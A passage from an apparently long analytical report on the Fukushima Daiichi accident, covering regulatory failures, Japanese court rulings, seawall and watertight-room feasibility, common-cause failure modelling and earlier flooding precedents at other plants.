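NISA put little pressure on TEPCO to act. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission explicitly mentioned tsunamis in its safety review guidelines for the first time. Safety functions had to survive any tsunami that one could "appropriately" expect, even if only rarely, during the life of the plant. The guidelines did not specify how rare an event operators had to consider.

NISA then wrote to the utilities asking them to check their existing plants against the new guidelines, but did not specifically request a new tsunami evaluation. By the end of 2010 it had received TEPCO's reports for Units 3, 4 and 5, which did not include a tsunami evaluation. The plan was to complete that part by 2016. In February 2011 NISA approved another ten years of operation for Unit 1. The review for that approval dealt with ageing components, and the Carnegie Endowment quotes a Japanese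 executive who thought it would have been "difficult to detect" the plant's weakness to tsunamis through such a review.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, TEPCO gave NISA the high results only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. So NISA had less information than TEPCO, but it had known about the 2002 assessment for more than eight years and could itself have asked for a calculation.

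Japanese reports and court rulings disagree on whether NISA could have ordered changes. The IAEA cites Japanese reports that the regulator had no authority to impose new requirements on a licensed plant. Several Japanese courts later held that the government could have used its powers under the Electricity Business Act. If the reports were right, Japan had no effective way to make an operator respond to new evidence, and any changes at Fukushima Daiichi depended on TEPCO acting voluntarily.

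### Too unsettled to require action, or preventable

Defenders of the decision argue that by 2008 seismologists had made many claims about the trench, and that nobody could know then which would prove important. Even the Headquarters did not foresee the earthquake that came. In January 2011 it repeated a forecast that gave a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi within 30 years. The actual earthquake released well over a hundred times as much energy as one of that size.

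NAIIC, the parliamentary commission, rejected this defence and called the accident man-made. In its view, TEPCO and the regulators had known enough to act but had postponed the work because they were too close to each other. In the Carnegie Endowment's paper, James Acton and Mark Hibbs reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They write that better methods "might" have revealed the danger, and they admit that warning signs are much easier to spot afterwards. They are more confident that raising or sealing the emergency power supplies, which was well-understood work, would have prevented a major accident even if the forecast had remained poor.

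Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu are harsher. In the press release *Study says Fukushima disaster was preventable*, Synolakis describes the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010 as the "last chance to avoid the accident". After that earthquake, TEPCO reassessed the plant, again used 5.7 m as the highest possible wave, and told an engineering conference in November 2010 that it had confirmed the safety of its plants. The press release also traces the 6.1 m estimate to earthquakes of magnitude 7.5, whereas the IAEA's account gives the main source a magnitude of 8. The criticism of TEPCO's position in November 2010 does not depend on this discrepancy, because by then the company had had calculations showing waves of 8 m and more for two years.

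The defenders are right that nobody predicted a magnitude 9 earthquake. The critics reply that nobody needed to, because the plant had to survive seawater on its main ground whatever the cause, and TEPCO had a calculation showing that seawater could reach it. The harder disagreement is about how much a company must do in response to one contested calculation. The court cases show that the answer depends on the protective measure in question.

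### What the courts decided

TEPCO's liability to residents is weak evidence about its judgement in 2008, because under Japanese law a nuclear plant's operator must compensate accident victims whether or not it was negligent. Residents who wanted a ruling on fault therefore also sued the state, which is liable only if it failed in its duty.

Plaintiffs suing over the disaster often won at first. In October 2017 the Fukushima District Court held both the state and TEPCO liable. According to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017), the judge found that both could have foreseen a tsunami of up to 15.7 m from the 2002 assessment, and called the government's inaction "extremely unreasonable". The Sendai High Court agreed in September 2020 and doubled the damages to 1.01 billion yen for 3,550 plaintiffs, as Unseen Japan's *High Court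 Blames TEPCO and Government in Fukushima Disaster* reports.

Japan's Supreme Court quashed that ruling on 17 June 2022. The majority in *2021 (Ju) 342* held that the state did not have to pay compensation for failing to use its regulatory powers. The judges decided four similar cases together by three votes to one. High courts had found against the state in three of the four, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body.

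The majority did not decide whether the 2002 assessment was reliable. It asked what would have happened if the state had ordered TEPCO to act, and reasoned that TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to fit its own calculation, in which the highest water came from the south-east. The real earthquake was much larger and sent water over the eastern front as well. The majority therefore thought that the site would probably have flooded anyway, and that the state's failure to act had not caused the damage. The judges also thought that, before the accident, the normal response to a high tsunami estimate was to keep the whole site dry, and that the state had no reason to expect measures for a site already under water.

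Judge Mamoru Miura dissented. He considered the assessment a sufficient reason for the government to act. Because a wall takes years to build and might prove too low, he thought an order should also have required TEPCO to make its buildings and important rooms watertight. He believed these measures were feasible and would have prevented the accident.

Two other cases concerned TEPCO's former executives. In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro of professional negligence causing death and injury in 2019. It reasoned that only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the evidence was not firm enough to oblige them to do so. The Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* notes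 that this ruling was at odds with a civil judgment six months earlier. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

In July 2022, ruling in a civil suit brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, the largest civil award in Japanese history. The court accepted that Muto could reasonably ask for a review, but faulted him for doing nothing about the danger in the meantime. It found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and critical rooms watertight in about two years.

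The Tokyo High Court reversed this award in June 2025. According to Particle.news' *Tokyo High Court Overturns 13.3 Trillion Yen Verdict Against Former TEPCO Executives*, the judges concluded that nobody could have predicted the earthquake and tsunami from the information available before March 2011. They too considered whether the executives should have stopped the plant, and found the assessment too weak to justify doing so. The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

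| Decision | Measure the judges considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial, 2019 | Shutting the plant down | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court majority, 2022 | A seawall fitted to the 2008 calculation | State not liable |
| Supreme Court dissent, 2022 | A seawall and watertight rooms | State liable |
| Shareholder suit, first ruling, 2022 | Watertight buildings and rooms | Executives liable |
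| Shareholder suit, appeal, 2025 | Shutting the plant down | Executives not liable |

A criminal court rightly requires stronger proof than a civil one. Even so, the judges who considered cheap measures found fault, while those who considered expensive ones did not. Much of the apparent disagreement about the science is about which measures it had to justify.

In 2026, courts followed the Supreme Court's ruling on the state. On 2 September, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs. It cleared the state, holding that there was a substantial possibility the accident would have happened anyway (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). The plaintiffs had asked for 2.9 billion yen. One of them, Akiko Morimatsu, complained that courts simply follow the 2022 precedent (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua,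 2026).

On 16 October the Sendai High Court cleared the state in a suit by residents of Tsushima, a district where 98% of the land is still closed to returning residents. It also refused their demand that the defendants restore the land. The plaintiffs intend to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to *故郷きれいにして返せ* (2026) in しんぶん赤旗, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. The Tokyo District Court dismissed another claim against the state on 28 October, though Caixin does not report its reasons. Jiji Press' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO* (2026) reports that 176 other evacuees settled with TEPCO at the Sapporo High Court in August and withdrew their claims against the government.

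These recent decisions add little to the engineering argument. The Osaka court relied on the Supreme Court's view of what a wall would have done, so its ruling is not an independent finding that protection would have failed.

### Would a wall have stopped the wave?

Whether a seawall would have stopped the 2011 tsunami depends on how literally TEPCO would have followed its calculation. The calculated wave was at most 9.3 m high in front of Units 1 to 4, where the ground stood at 10 m. A designer planning only for that wave could have built high walls at the southern and northern ends and left the front open. The actual wave came almost head-on and rose well above the ground there, so those walls would have failed, as the Supreme Court's majority assumed.

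A continuous wall would probably have been high enough, provided that it survived the earthquake and the force of the water. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers discussed a wall about 10 m high on the 10 m ground, so its top would have been at about OP +20 m, or +19.3 m after the ground sank. The highest flood marks around Units 1 to 4 were at 15.5 m, and the Carnegie Endowment mentions more than 17 m in a few places. Water rises further when a wall stops it, by up to v²/2g, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 8 m/s this adds about 3.3 m to the 13.1 m at the shore, for a total of 16.4 m.

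There is a strong argument that a careful engineer would have built a continuous wall instead of leaving the front open. The calculated margin there was only 0.7 m and depended on an uncertain tsunami source. Moving the fault or adding a little slip could easily have used it up. But TEPCO had followed its calculations closely before, raising the pumps by 200 mm in 2002, so the majority's assumption about the company is plausible.

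With either design, four years of work starting in July 2008 would have ended in the summer of 2012, more than a year after the tsunami. A wall could have been ready in time only if TEPCO had acted on the assessment earlier, or if the government had ordered it to.

A successful wall on the main ground would still have left the seawater pumps outside it. Like higher ground, it would have saved some power but not the heat sink. With dry switchgear, the air-cooled generators 2B and 4B could have kept running, and operators could have shared their power through the links between units. Cooling would still have been harder than at Unit 6, because Units 1 to 3 had been running until that afternoon.

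### Would watertight rooms have helped?

Sealed rooms would have been ready in time if the Tokyo District Court's estimate of two years was right, and their protection did not depend on the wave's direction. However, they might not have been strong enough. TEPCO's calculation put about 2 to 2.6 m of water around the buildings of Unit 4, while the real flood was up to 5.5 m deep. For a ground-level door 1 m wide and 2 m high, the force of still water increases from about 3.3 tonnes at a depth of 2.6 m to 9.2 tonnes at 5.5 m, and moving water and debris add more. A door built exactly for the calculated depth might have burst, though one with a generous safety factor might have held.

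Sealing also has to be thorough, because water entered the buildings by many routes. Diesel engines are especially hard to seal in because of their air intakes. Batteries and switchgear need much less air, and they were what Units 1, 2 and 4 lacked most. If TEPCO had sealed the switchgear rooms below generators 2B and 4B, as well as the panels those generators fed, both generators might have kept supplying power.

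At the Tokai Daini plant, the wall around the seawater pumps was up when the tsunami came, but workers had sealed the pipe openings in only one of the two pump pits. One cooling pump failed, in the unsealed pit. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps for two more generators. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that without the work the plant would almost certainly have lost all three. The case shows how much unsealed openings matter, but the water there was lower than the wall, so it does not show how seals behave under several metres of flood.

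Watertight rooms would probably have saved some equipment, but nobody can be sure that they would have saved enough in each unit. Even a few working batteries and panels would have made a large difference on 11 March. A failed seal also floods only one room, which is less serious than a failed seawall exposing every building behind it.

### A rule for acting before the experts agree

An operator can compare the cost of an interim measure with the loss it would expect to avoid while it waits. The measure is worth taking if:

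C < w × r × T × e × L

C is the cost of the measure, w is the probability that the new evidence is right, and r is the yearly chance of a damaging flood if it is right. T is the number of years until experts are likely to agree, L is the loss from an accident, and e is the share of the expected loss that the measure would prevent.

We can roughly estimate what this would have meant in 2008. The assessment implied an earthquake off Fukushima about every 530 years. Not every one would flood the main ground, so r can be 1 in 1,000 a year. We assume that an interim measure prevents half of the expected loss, and use the sum in the shareholder suit, 13.3 trillion yen, for L. For the length of the wait, three years is a hopeful estimate for a scientific review, and eight years runs to 2016, when TEPCO was due to complete its tsunami evaluation.

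| Probability that the new evidence is right | Worth spending for a 3-year wait | Worth spending for an 8-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 billion yen | 27 billion yen |
| 10% | 2 billion yen | 5.3 billion yen |
| 1% | 0.2 billion yen | 0.5 billion yen |

Someone who gave the assessment only a 10% chance of being right should still have spent up to 2 billion yen on protection during a three-year wait. That would have paid for a good deal of sealing and some spare electrical equipment on high ground, but not a wall. The assumed loss from an accident is the least certain number, because nobody in 2008 knew what an accident would cost. If the loss were a tenth as large, every figure in the table would also fall to a tenth, and only the simplest measures would be worth their cost at a 10% chance.

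The formula limits spending on unlikely hypotheses, so it addresses an objection operators may raise, that they hear too many alarming hypotheses to respond to all of them. A hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right justifies only a tenth as much spending as one with a 10% chance. To use the formula, the operator also has to state a probability. TEPCO's reasons for waiting showed that the evidence for a larger wave was disputed, but to justify spending almost nothing, the company would have needed to put the chance that the hypothesis was right well below 1%.

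A seawall has to be judged differently, because it protects the plant for decades and a review may change its position and height. An operator can reasonably delay building one if starting early risks wasting most of the money and if the operator takes cheaper measures in the meantime. Those measures should work whichever tsunami source turns out to be right.

The operator should also decide in advance how long it will wait for the review. The longer it waits, the more spending it can justify, but a company that has asked for a review has little reason to hurry the reviewers. A regulator can correct this by setting a date after which the operator must design for the higher estimate unless the review has ruled it out.

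## Finding shared dependencies and estimating their risk

An operator can work out what a flood would do to its plant without knowing how likely the flood is, because the effects depend on cables, rooms and floor heights that appear on the plant's drawings. TEPCO could therefore have looked for the shared weakness at Fukushima Daiichi at any time, whatever seismologists thought about the Japan Trench.

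Checking components one at a time does not reveal such a weakness. Nuclear designers usually require a safety system to keep working when any one of its components fails, and the IAEA found that the AC and DC supplies at Fukushima Daiichi met this requirement. In *Mitigating Consequences of Flooding in a Typical Boiling Water Reactor*, Salehi (2018) found that no single component failure made core damage more likely at a similar reactor, but that losing all AC and DC power for more than a day could damage the core.

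### Tracing what each function needs

A reviewer looking for a common cause first lists the functions, rather than the components, needed to keep the fuel cool. For each function, the reviewer records what it depends on, what those things depend on in turn, and the room and floor height of every item. The reviewer then asks which single event would remove something essential to every function.

The table does this for Unit 2 as it was before the flood. Unit 2 is a useful test because its air-cooled generator, 2B, made its power supply look fairly diverse.

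| Function | What it needs | Lowest essential item |
|---|---|---|
| AC power from generator 2A | Seawater cooling, switchgear | Generator in the turbine building basement, OP +1.9 m |
| AC power from generator 2B | Air cooling, switchgear | Switchgear in the basements of the common pool and turbine buildings |
| Injecting water at high pressure | Steam from the reactor, DC power for control | Batteries in the turbine building basement |
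| Lowering the reactor's pressure | Compressed nitrogen, DC power | Batteries in the turbine building basement |
| Injecting water at low pressure | AC power, seawater cooling, DC power for control | Switchgear and batteries in the turbine building basement |
| Carrying heat to the sea | AC power, seawater pumps, DC power for control | Switchgear and batteries in the turbine building basement |
| Reading water level and pressure | DC power | Batteries in the turbine building basement |

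A fire in generator 2A's room would disable the item in one row of the table. A wave that covered the seafront pumps but stayed below the main ground level would disable three: generator 2A, low-pressure injection and the path to the sea. Water in the turbine building basement would disable all seven. Even generator 2B depended on that basement, because its current passed through a panel there on the way to Unit 2's equipment.

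A few weeks after the accident, Epstein (2011) pointed out in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* that generators below ground level are at risk from any source of flooding, including typhoons and broken pipes as well as tsunamis.

The AC and DC supplies were at the same floor level, which appears only on the building drawings. A wiring diagram alone would not have revealed this weakness, because it shows the two supplies as largely separate, at least until the batteries run down and need AC power to recharge. Electrical and civil engineers may each have half of the information and see nothing wrong.

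The table also doesn't show how equipment behaves when it loses power or another supply it needs. According to the IAEA, Unit 2's steam-driven pump probably ran for about three days without control power, because operators had started it before the tsunami arrived. But the valves for lowering the reactor's pressure and venting the containment stayed shut without DC power and compressed gas. A careful reviewer would add a column for this, because a valve that closes when it loses power may be safe after a pipe break but dangerous in a blackout.

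### The beta-factor model

Tracing shared dependencies shows how one event can disable several systems, but not how often to expect it. For ordinary equipment failures, analysts often estimate that frequency with the beta-factor model. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American company General Atomic, introduced the model in 1975 for studies of gas-cooled reactors.

Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, and each fails 2% of the times it is needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail together with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But the same mechanic may make the same mistake on both, or both may run on the same contaminated fuel. The model therefore assumes that a fraction β of each generator's failures comes from a shared cause and strikes all copies at once. If q is the chance that one generator fails, the chance that both fail is:

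((1 − β)q)² + βq

The first term is the chance of two separate failures, and the second is the chance of a shared one. With q = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the terms are 0.00036 and 0.001, which add up to about 0.0014. That is more than three times the probability if all failures were independent, although only one failure in twenty is shared.

A blackout also requires the loss of the grid. If that happens 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, the plant would have about 7 × 10⁻⁵ blackouts a year, or one in roughly 15,000 years. If a flood also disables everything once in 1,000 years, a rate close to some later estimates for large tsunamis on the Fukushima coast, it adds 10⁻³ blackouts a year, about 15 times as many as all the other causes together.

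The next table shows what happens when the plant buys more generators and puts them in the same rooms.

| Generators | Blackouts a year, independent failures | With β = 0.05 | With β = 0.05 and the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.07 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |

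If failures were independent, a third generator would make blackouts 50 times rarer. With β = 0.05 it prevents only about a quarter of them, and with the flood included it prevents less than 2%. The model somewhat overstates the risk with three or more generators, because a real shared cause may disable only two of them. Later models have separate fractions for such cases, but using them would not change the last column much.

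The same third generator would help far more on high ground, with its own dry switchgear, batteries and cooling. If it also failed 2% of the time, a flood would cause a blackout only once in 50,000 years, and the total blackout rate would fall by a factor of about 15, to about 7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, with the same number of generators.

The flood frequency is an assumption that heavily affects the result. But the other causes of a blackout would become more important only if the flood were rarer than once in about 15,000 years.

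### Why β misses a flood

Analysts estimate β from records of equipment failures. If a database contains 200 generator failures and 10 of them came from shared causes, β is 0.05. Most of the recorded failures come from ordinary problems such as faulty parts, bad fuel and maintenance errors. A flood that hits a plant once in 1,000 years will probably be missing from a few hundred reactor-years of records. When analysts know of such an event, they usually leave it out of β and treat it as an external hazard that needs its own calculation. If nobody does that calculation, the plant's overall risk estimate omits the flood.

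A larger β would not solve the problem. Even with β = 1, where every generator failure is shared, the example gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 10⁻³ blackouts a year, which only equals the flood's contribution and leaves nothing for the other causes. This is because β is a fraction of the failures the generators already have. Better maintenance might halve those failures, including the shared ones, but it would not make the sea less likely to reach the basement.

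Analysts also estimate β separately for each group of similar components, such as diesel generators or batteries. They might then multiply the groups' failure probabilities as if the groups failed independently, even though a flood can disable both at once. The loss of the grid may not be independent either, because the earthquake that causes the tsunami can also bring down power lines, as it did in 2011.

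The model is still useful because it corrects a serious error in simply multiplying probabilities, and it works reasonably well for everyday shared failures. But a flood needs a separate entry in the analysis, with its own frequency and a list of everything it disables.

### What the plant's risk assessments left out

In a probabilistic safety assessment, analysts list events that could start an accident, work out which combinations of failures would then damage the core, and add up their frequencies. TEPCO included such results in the safety reviews it did every ten years. The IAEA gives these figures for the four units in the southern group.

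| Unit | Date of review | Core damage per year | Average interval | Share from blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2010 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 26 million years | 6% |
| 2 | June 2001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 million years | 44% |
| 3 | March 2006 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 million years | 16% |
| 4 | March 2008 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million years | 25% |

The figures covered only internal events, meaning failures of the plant's own equipment. TEPCO's analysts left out tsunamis, earthquakes, fires and floods inside the buildings, accidents in the fuel pools, and accidents at more than one unit. They were also optimistic about blackouts, putting the chance of restoring grid power within 30 minutes at 95% and assuming that a neighbouring unit could share its power. Both assumptions are fairly reasonable when a generator breaks at one unit, but a flood can ruin the switchgear needed to use grid power and black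 out the neighbouring unit as well.

In the worked example above, a 95% chance of quick recovery would cut the frequency of long blackouts from ordinary causes to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The flood's contribution would stay at 10⁻³ a year, so it would be about 300 times that of ordinary causes instead of 15 times. As the estimated risk from ordinary failures falls, whatever the analysts left out makes up a larger share of the plant's total risk.

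The IAEA notes that even for internal events, the results were at least 100 times lower than those for similar reactors elsewhere, and thinks TEPCO should have investigated the difference. TEPCO recalls in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that it took the comparison with foreign reactors as confirmation that its own were no worse.

Epstein, a risk analyst, warned that small numbers from complicated calculations can create a false sense of security. The warning was about official earthquake forecasts, one of which gave Fukushima Daiichi a 0.0% chance of very strong shaking within 30 years. It applies equally to a core damage frequency of once in 26 million years, since few readers would guess from that figure that the calculation excluded hazards from the sea.

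Unit 6 had more separation in its electrical system than the older units. According to the IAEA, TEPCO declined to make similar changes to the older units partly because the assessments showed an acceptably low risk. Those assessments left out flooding, so they could not have shown much benefit from protecting against it.

TEPCO had some excuses for not assessing external hazards in this way. Japanese rules did not require it. NISA asked for earthquake risk assessments in 2006, but TEPCO had not finished the one for Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami came. Few operators anywhere studied accidents at several units at once. Methods for assessing tsunami risk were still being developed, and TEPCO says its safety designers thought they could not justify expensive work without reliable methods. The IAEA replies that analysts can report large uncertainties and test how much they affect the result.

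A tsunami risk assessment might still have overlooked the emergency equipment in the basement. The Association for the Study of Failure (2011) quotes a Japanese study from before the accident in which the analysts assumed that turbine buildings contained no equipment for emergency core cooling, and therefore ignored the effect of seawater there. At Fukushima Daiichi, the turbine buildings held most of the diesel generators and batteries. The analysts needed to trace the dependencies first, because a hazard calculation based on the wrong list of equipment is of little use.

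### The 1991 leak at Unit 1

The first warning came in 1991, when a corroded pipe in the turbine building basement of Unit 1 leaked seawater at 20 m³ an hour. The water entered a diesel generator room through the door and the cable openings. At that rate, the water in a room with a floor area of 100 m² would rise 20 cm an hour.

The leak showed that water in the basement could reach the emergency power supply through the door and cable openings, even without a tsunami. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no action to protect the generators. According to TEPCO, engineers at the plant drafted plans in the late 1990s to protect against internal flooding and fire, but lacked the capability to carry them out.

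Because of this leak, the IAEA estimates that flooding of the generators, batteries and switchgear had a frequency of at least 10⁻³ per reactor-year. This is a rough judgement. The six units had run for about 200 reactor-years by 2011, so one leak into a generator room suggests a rate of about 5 × 10⁻³. One such leak in five would have to spread to all the power equipment to give a rate of 10⁻³, and a slow leak gives operators time to stop it. Even if only one in 500 became that serious, the rate would be 10⁻⁵, more than 250 times Unit 1's reported core damage frequency.

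### The floods at Blayais and Madras

In December 1999 a storm drove waves up the estuary beside the Blayais plant in south-west France and partly flooded two reactor units. The flood walls were high enough for the highest tide, but their designers had not allowed for the added force of waves. Water entered through damaged openings for pipes and cables and disabled parts of several safety systems, including emergency cooling. It also affected one of the two redundant trains that supplied the plant with cooling water. If a similar seal had failed on the other train, the plant would have lost its heat sink. The same storm also briefly cut off grid power and access for outside help.

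The owner, Électricité de France, reviewed all 19 of its nuclear sites. Its engineers listed every way water could arrive, identified the equipment to protect, and looked for gaps in the defences. The company then raised or reinforced dykes, installed watertight doors and sealed openings. The Carnegie Endowment notes that other European operators also strengthened their plants after the flood, and argues that TEPCO could and should have done the same.

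TEPCO knew about the flood at Blayais but looked only at its cause. Its reviewers confirmed that Japanese designers had accounted for the most severe conceivable tsunamis and high tides, and concluded that the French problem did not apply. TEPCO later admitted that the reviewers had paid no attention to how easily a flood could cut off all power, or to what the French had done about it. It also admitted that its staff had feared extra costs and work, and had worried that acknowledging this risk could lead to a long shutdown or the loss of the plant's permit.

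TEPCO made much the same mistake in responding to a blackout at Taiwan's Maanshan plant in March 2001. A power line fault had cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency generators failed to start. TEPCO reported that its own inspections and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, and the Japanese authorities accepted this. The report dealt with generator failures but didn't address what a plant would do without its generators.

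The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 was a closer precedent for Fukushima. It flooded the seawater pumps of the Madras plant in India. The operators kept the fuel cool and nothing else was damaged, so the event received Level 0, the lowest rating on the international scale. The Indian operator and regulator still recognised that the outcome could have been much worse. The plant gained another diesel generator and two diesel fire pumps 2 m above ground level, along with a protective wall and a tsunami warning system. Workers also moved an uninterruptible power supply higher.

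TEPCO screened out the Madras event because of its low rating, according to the IAEA. The rating was based on what happened, but a reviewer needs to know what a slightly larger wave would have done. TEPCO started a long-term review of how to make its pumps and motors watertight, but its staff did not treat the event as a general warning about losing the heat sink.

TEPCO learned more readily from its own experience than from that of others. After an earthquake struck its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, it made improvements at all three of its nuclear stations. The IAEA found that operators and regulators elsewhere also responded more thoroughly to events in their own country than to events abroad.

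### The flooding study of 2006

In 2000, Japan's industry ministry asked how a tsunami twice as high as the calculated one would affect Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO answered that the seawater pumps would stop at OP +10 m, according to a chronology on the website of the Science Council of Japan.

From January to July 2006, NISA and JNES, its technical support organisation, held a study group on flooding, which the utilities attended as observers. The Madras flood and concerns about internal flooding at American plants had prompted it. The group chose one or two reactors at each of five plants and assumed that water stood 1 m above the ground for an unlimited time, without asking how likely this was.

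At Fukushima Daiichi the group chose Unit 5, whose main buildings stood on ground at OP +13 m. The results sheet of 2 August 2006, which TEPCO released in 2012, gives two cases:

- At OP +10 m, no water would enter the buildings, but the seawater pumps would fail. The unit would lose its diesel generators and emergency core-cooling systems.
- At OP +14 m, water would enter the turbine building through the large equipment entrance and the service building. The unit would also lose its power equipment and its steam-driven cooling pump.

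An extra 4 m of water was therefore the difference between a serious accident with one means of cooling left and the loss of every system on the list. The group inspected Unit 5 to check the result. The sheet shows the same losses at Onagawa Unit 2 with water at OP +15.8 m, so the result was not unique to Fukushima.

Choosing Unit 5 for the study made the plant look safer than it was. Units 1 to 4 stood 3 m lower, so water at OP +11 m would have been 1 m above their ground, while the same depth at Unit 5 required OP +14 m. People who later remembered the study as a warning about a 14 m tsunami were using the figure for Unit 5's higher ground.

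According to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), NISA officials said that the agency and TEPCO had known about the danger to the power supply since at least 2006. TEPCO disputed what this meant, arguing in *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012) that the group had only examined the effects of an assumed flood, and that equipment under water would inevitably fail. In the same document, TEPCO said that NISA had afterwards accepted the civil engineers' method for calculating tsunami heights, but warned that a higher wave could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core, and wanted plants with little margin to consider specific measures. According to another TEPCO statement, NISA gave this message orally to the utilities' federation in October 2006 and did not mention flooded buildings.

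NISA's request reached the head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and the company began to study watertight motors for the pumps. It did not extend this work to the entrances, switchgear or batteries. NISA shares the blame because its request covered only the pumps, even though its own study had shown water entering the turbine building.

TEPCO was right that the study did not estimate probability. The assumption of unlimited flooding was also cautious, although in 2011 the water disabled most of the power supply within minutes. But once a company knows that water on the site will cut all power, it can use the frequency of such floods as a rough estimate of the frequency of core damage. In TEPCO's trial calculation of July 2006, the frequency of waves above 10 m was about 25 to 250 times the core damage frequency the company reported for Unit 1 four years later.

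Combining the two results might not have changed TEPCO's mind, because even the higher frequency was a tenth of the IAEA's target of 10⁻⁴ a year for existing plants. But it would have shown that the sea was a much larger threat to the plant than all the equipment failures in the assessment, and that spending money on doors and switchgear would reduce the risk more than adding another generator in the basement.

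The IAEA found that the people who calculated the possible tsunami heights had no training in nuclear systems and did not understand that a flood could cut off all power and damage the core. They also failed to tell the departments responsible for the plant's design and safety that the water might rise far above the site.

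## Preparing for a flood higher than the design wave

An operator that learns of a larger possible wave can raise the plant's design wave height, but the new height may also be too low. The operator therefore has to decide how to cool the reactors if a flood exceeds it. TEPCO had made some preparations for a loss of power, but none for one caused by a flood.

### Why a little more water can do so much more damage

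A cliff-edge effect is a very large loss of safety caused by a small excess over a limit. Flooding is much more prone to this effect than earthquake shaking is. On 11 March 2011, both hazards exceeded what Fukushima Daiichi's designers had assumed, less than an hour apart.

TEPCO's instruments recorded a horizontal acceleration of 550 cm/s² at the base of Unit 2's reactor building, 26% above the design value of 438, yet the IAEA found no notable damage to safety equipment. Engineers who design against earthquakes add an allowance at nearly every step. They assume strong shaking, count on less strength than the steel has, and keep the stress well below the breaking point. With three allowances of 30% each, a structure could carry about 2.2 (1.3³) times its nominal load. Steel also tends to bend before it breaks, and a pump on a slightly bent support may still run.

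Electrical equipment has no comparable reserve against water. A switchgear panel works normally with water just below its terminals and can fail when the water covers them. Equipment on the same floor floods at nearly the same time. The table shows the steps for Units 1 to 4, assuming the earthquake has already cut off grid power.

| Water level around Units 1–4 | Equipment lost | Cooling that remains |
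|---|---|---|
| Up to OP +6.1 m | None, if TEPCO's work on the pumps was sound | All of it |
| +6.1 m to about +10 m | Seawater pumps and the generators they cool | Temporary cooling, with batteries and two air-cooled generators |
| Well above +10 m | Switchgear and most batteries as well | Whatever can run without AC power |

The edge is steep rather than vertical, because water needs time to get in. The flow through an entrance of width b, with water standing h metres deep at the sill, is roughly:

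Q = 1.7 × b × h^1.5 cubic metres per second

Suppose that a 5 m wide entrance stays open for five minutes above a basement with a floor of 1,000 m².

| Depth at the entrance | Depth in the basement after five minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 8 cm |
| 0.5 m | 90 cm |
| 1.0 m | 2.6 m |

Many electrical panels would survive 8 cm of water on the floor, but few batteries or generators would survive 2.6 m. When a flood is only slightly higher than the design wave, a raised sill or a closed door can therefore greatly reduce the damage, even if the door leaks.

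The contrast between the two hazards is a little unfair to the plant's designers, because the shaking exceeded its design value by 26%, while the tsunami was more than twice as high as TEPCO's last estimate. A tsunami that exceeded the estimate by the same proportion would have reached 7.7 m and would not have flooded the ground around the main buildings. That ground was almost 4 m above the estimate, but the buildings had hardly any protection against a wave that exceeded this margin.

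### What the blackout plans assumed

Japanese rules required designers to consider only a short blackout, which in practice meant about 30 minutes. The Nuclear Safety Commission's 1990 design guide allowed them to ignore a long one, on the assumption that crews would repair a power line or a generator. NAIIC, the parliamentary commission, found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had reconsidered the rule in the early 1990s and then asked the utilities to supply the reasons for keeping it.

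Eight hours of battery power at Fukushima Daiichi was generous by that standard, but grid power did not return to Units 1 and 2 until 20 March, according to the National Research Council. That was nine days after the earthquake, or 27 times as long as the batteries were supposed to last.

In the 1990s TEPCO also prepared ways to share power between units, inject water through the fire-protection pipes and vent the containment. These measures were sensible for a breakdown at one unit, but the flood disabled equipment they depended on.

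| Provision | What planners assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | AC power would return within eight hours | Units 1, 2 and 4 lost DC power almost at once |
| Power links between units | A neighbour would have power to spare | None of Units 1 to 4 had any |
| Water through the fire-protection pipes | Operators could open relief valves to lower the pressure | The valves lacked battery power |
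| Containment vents | Operators could work the valves from the control room | Crews had to plan and attempt the work by hand |
| Written procedures | The cause lay inside the plant and the instruments worked | The operators had neither readings nor controls in Units 1 and 2 |

A government investigation committee led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura described operators reading the manuals by flashlight. The manuals had no instructions for losing all AC and DC power. Operators had to guess the state of the reactors and make up procedures as they went.

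### Unit 1: a valve that closed for safety

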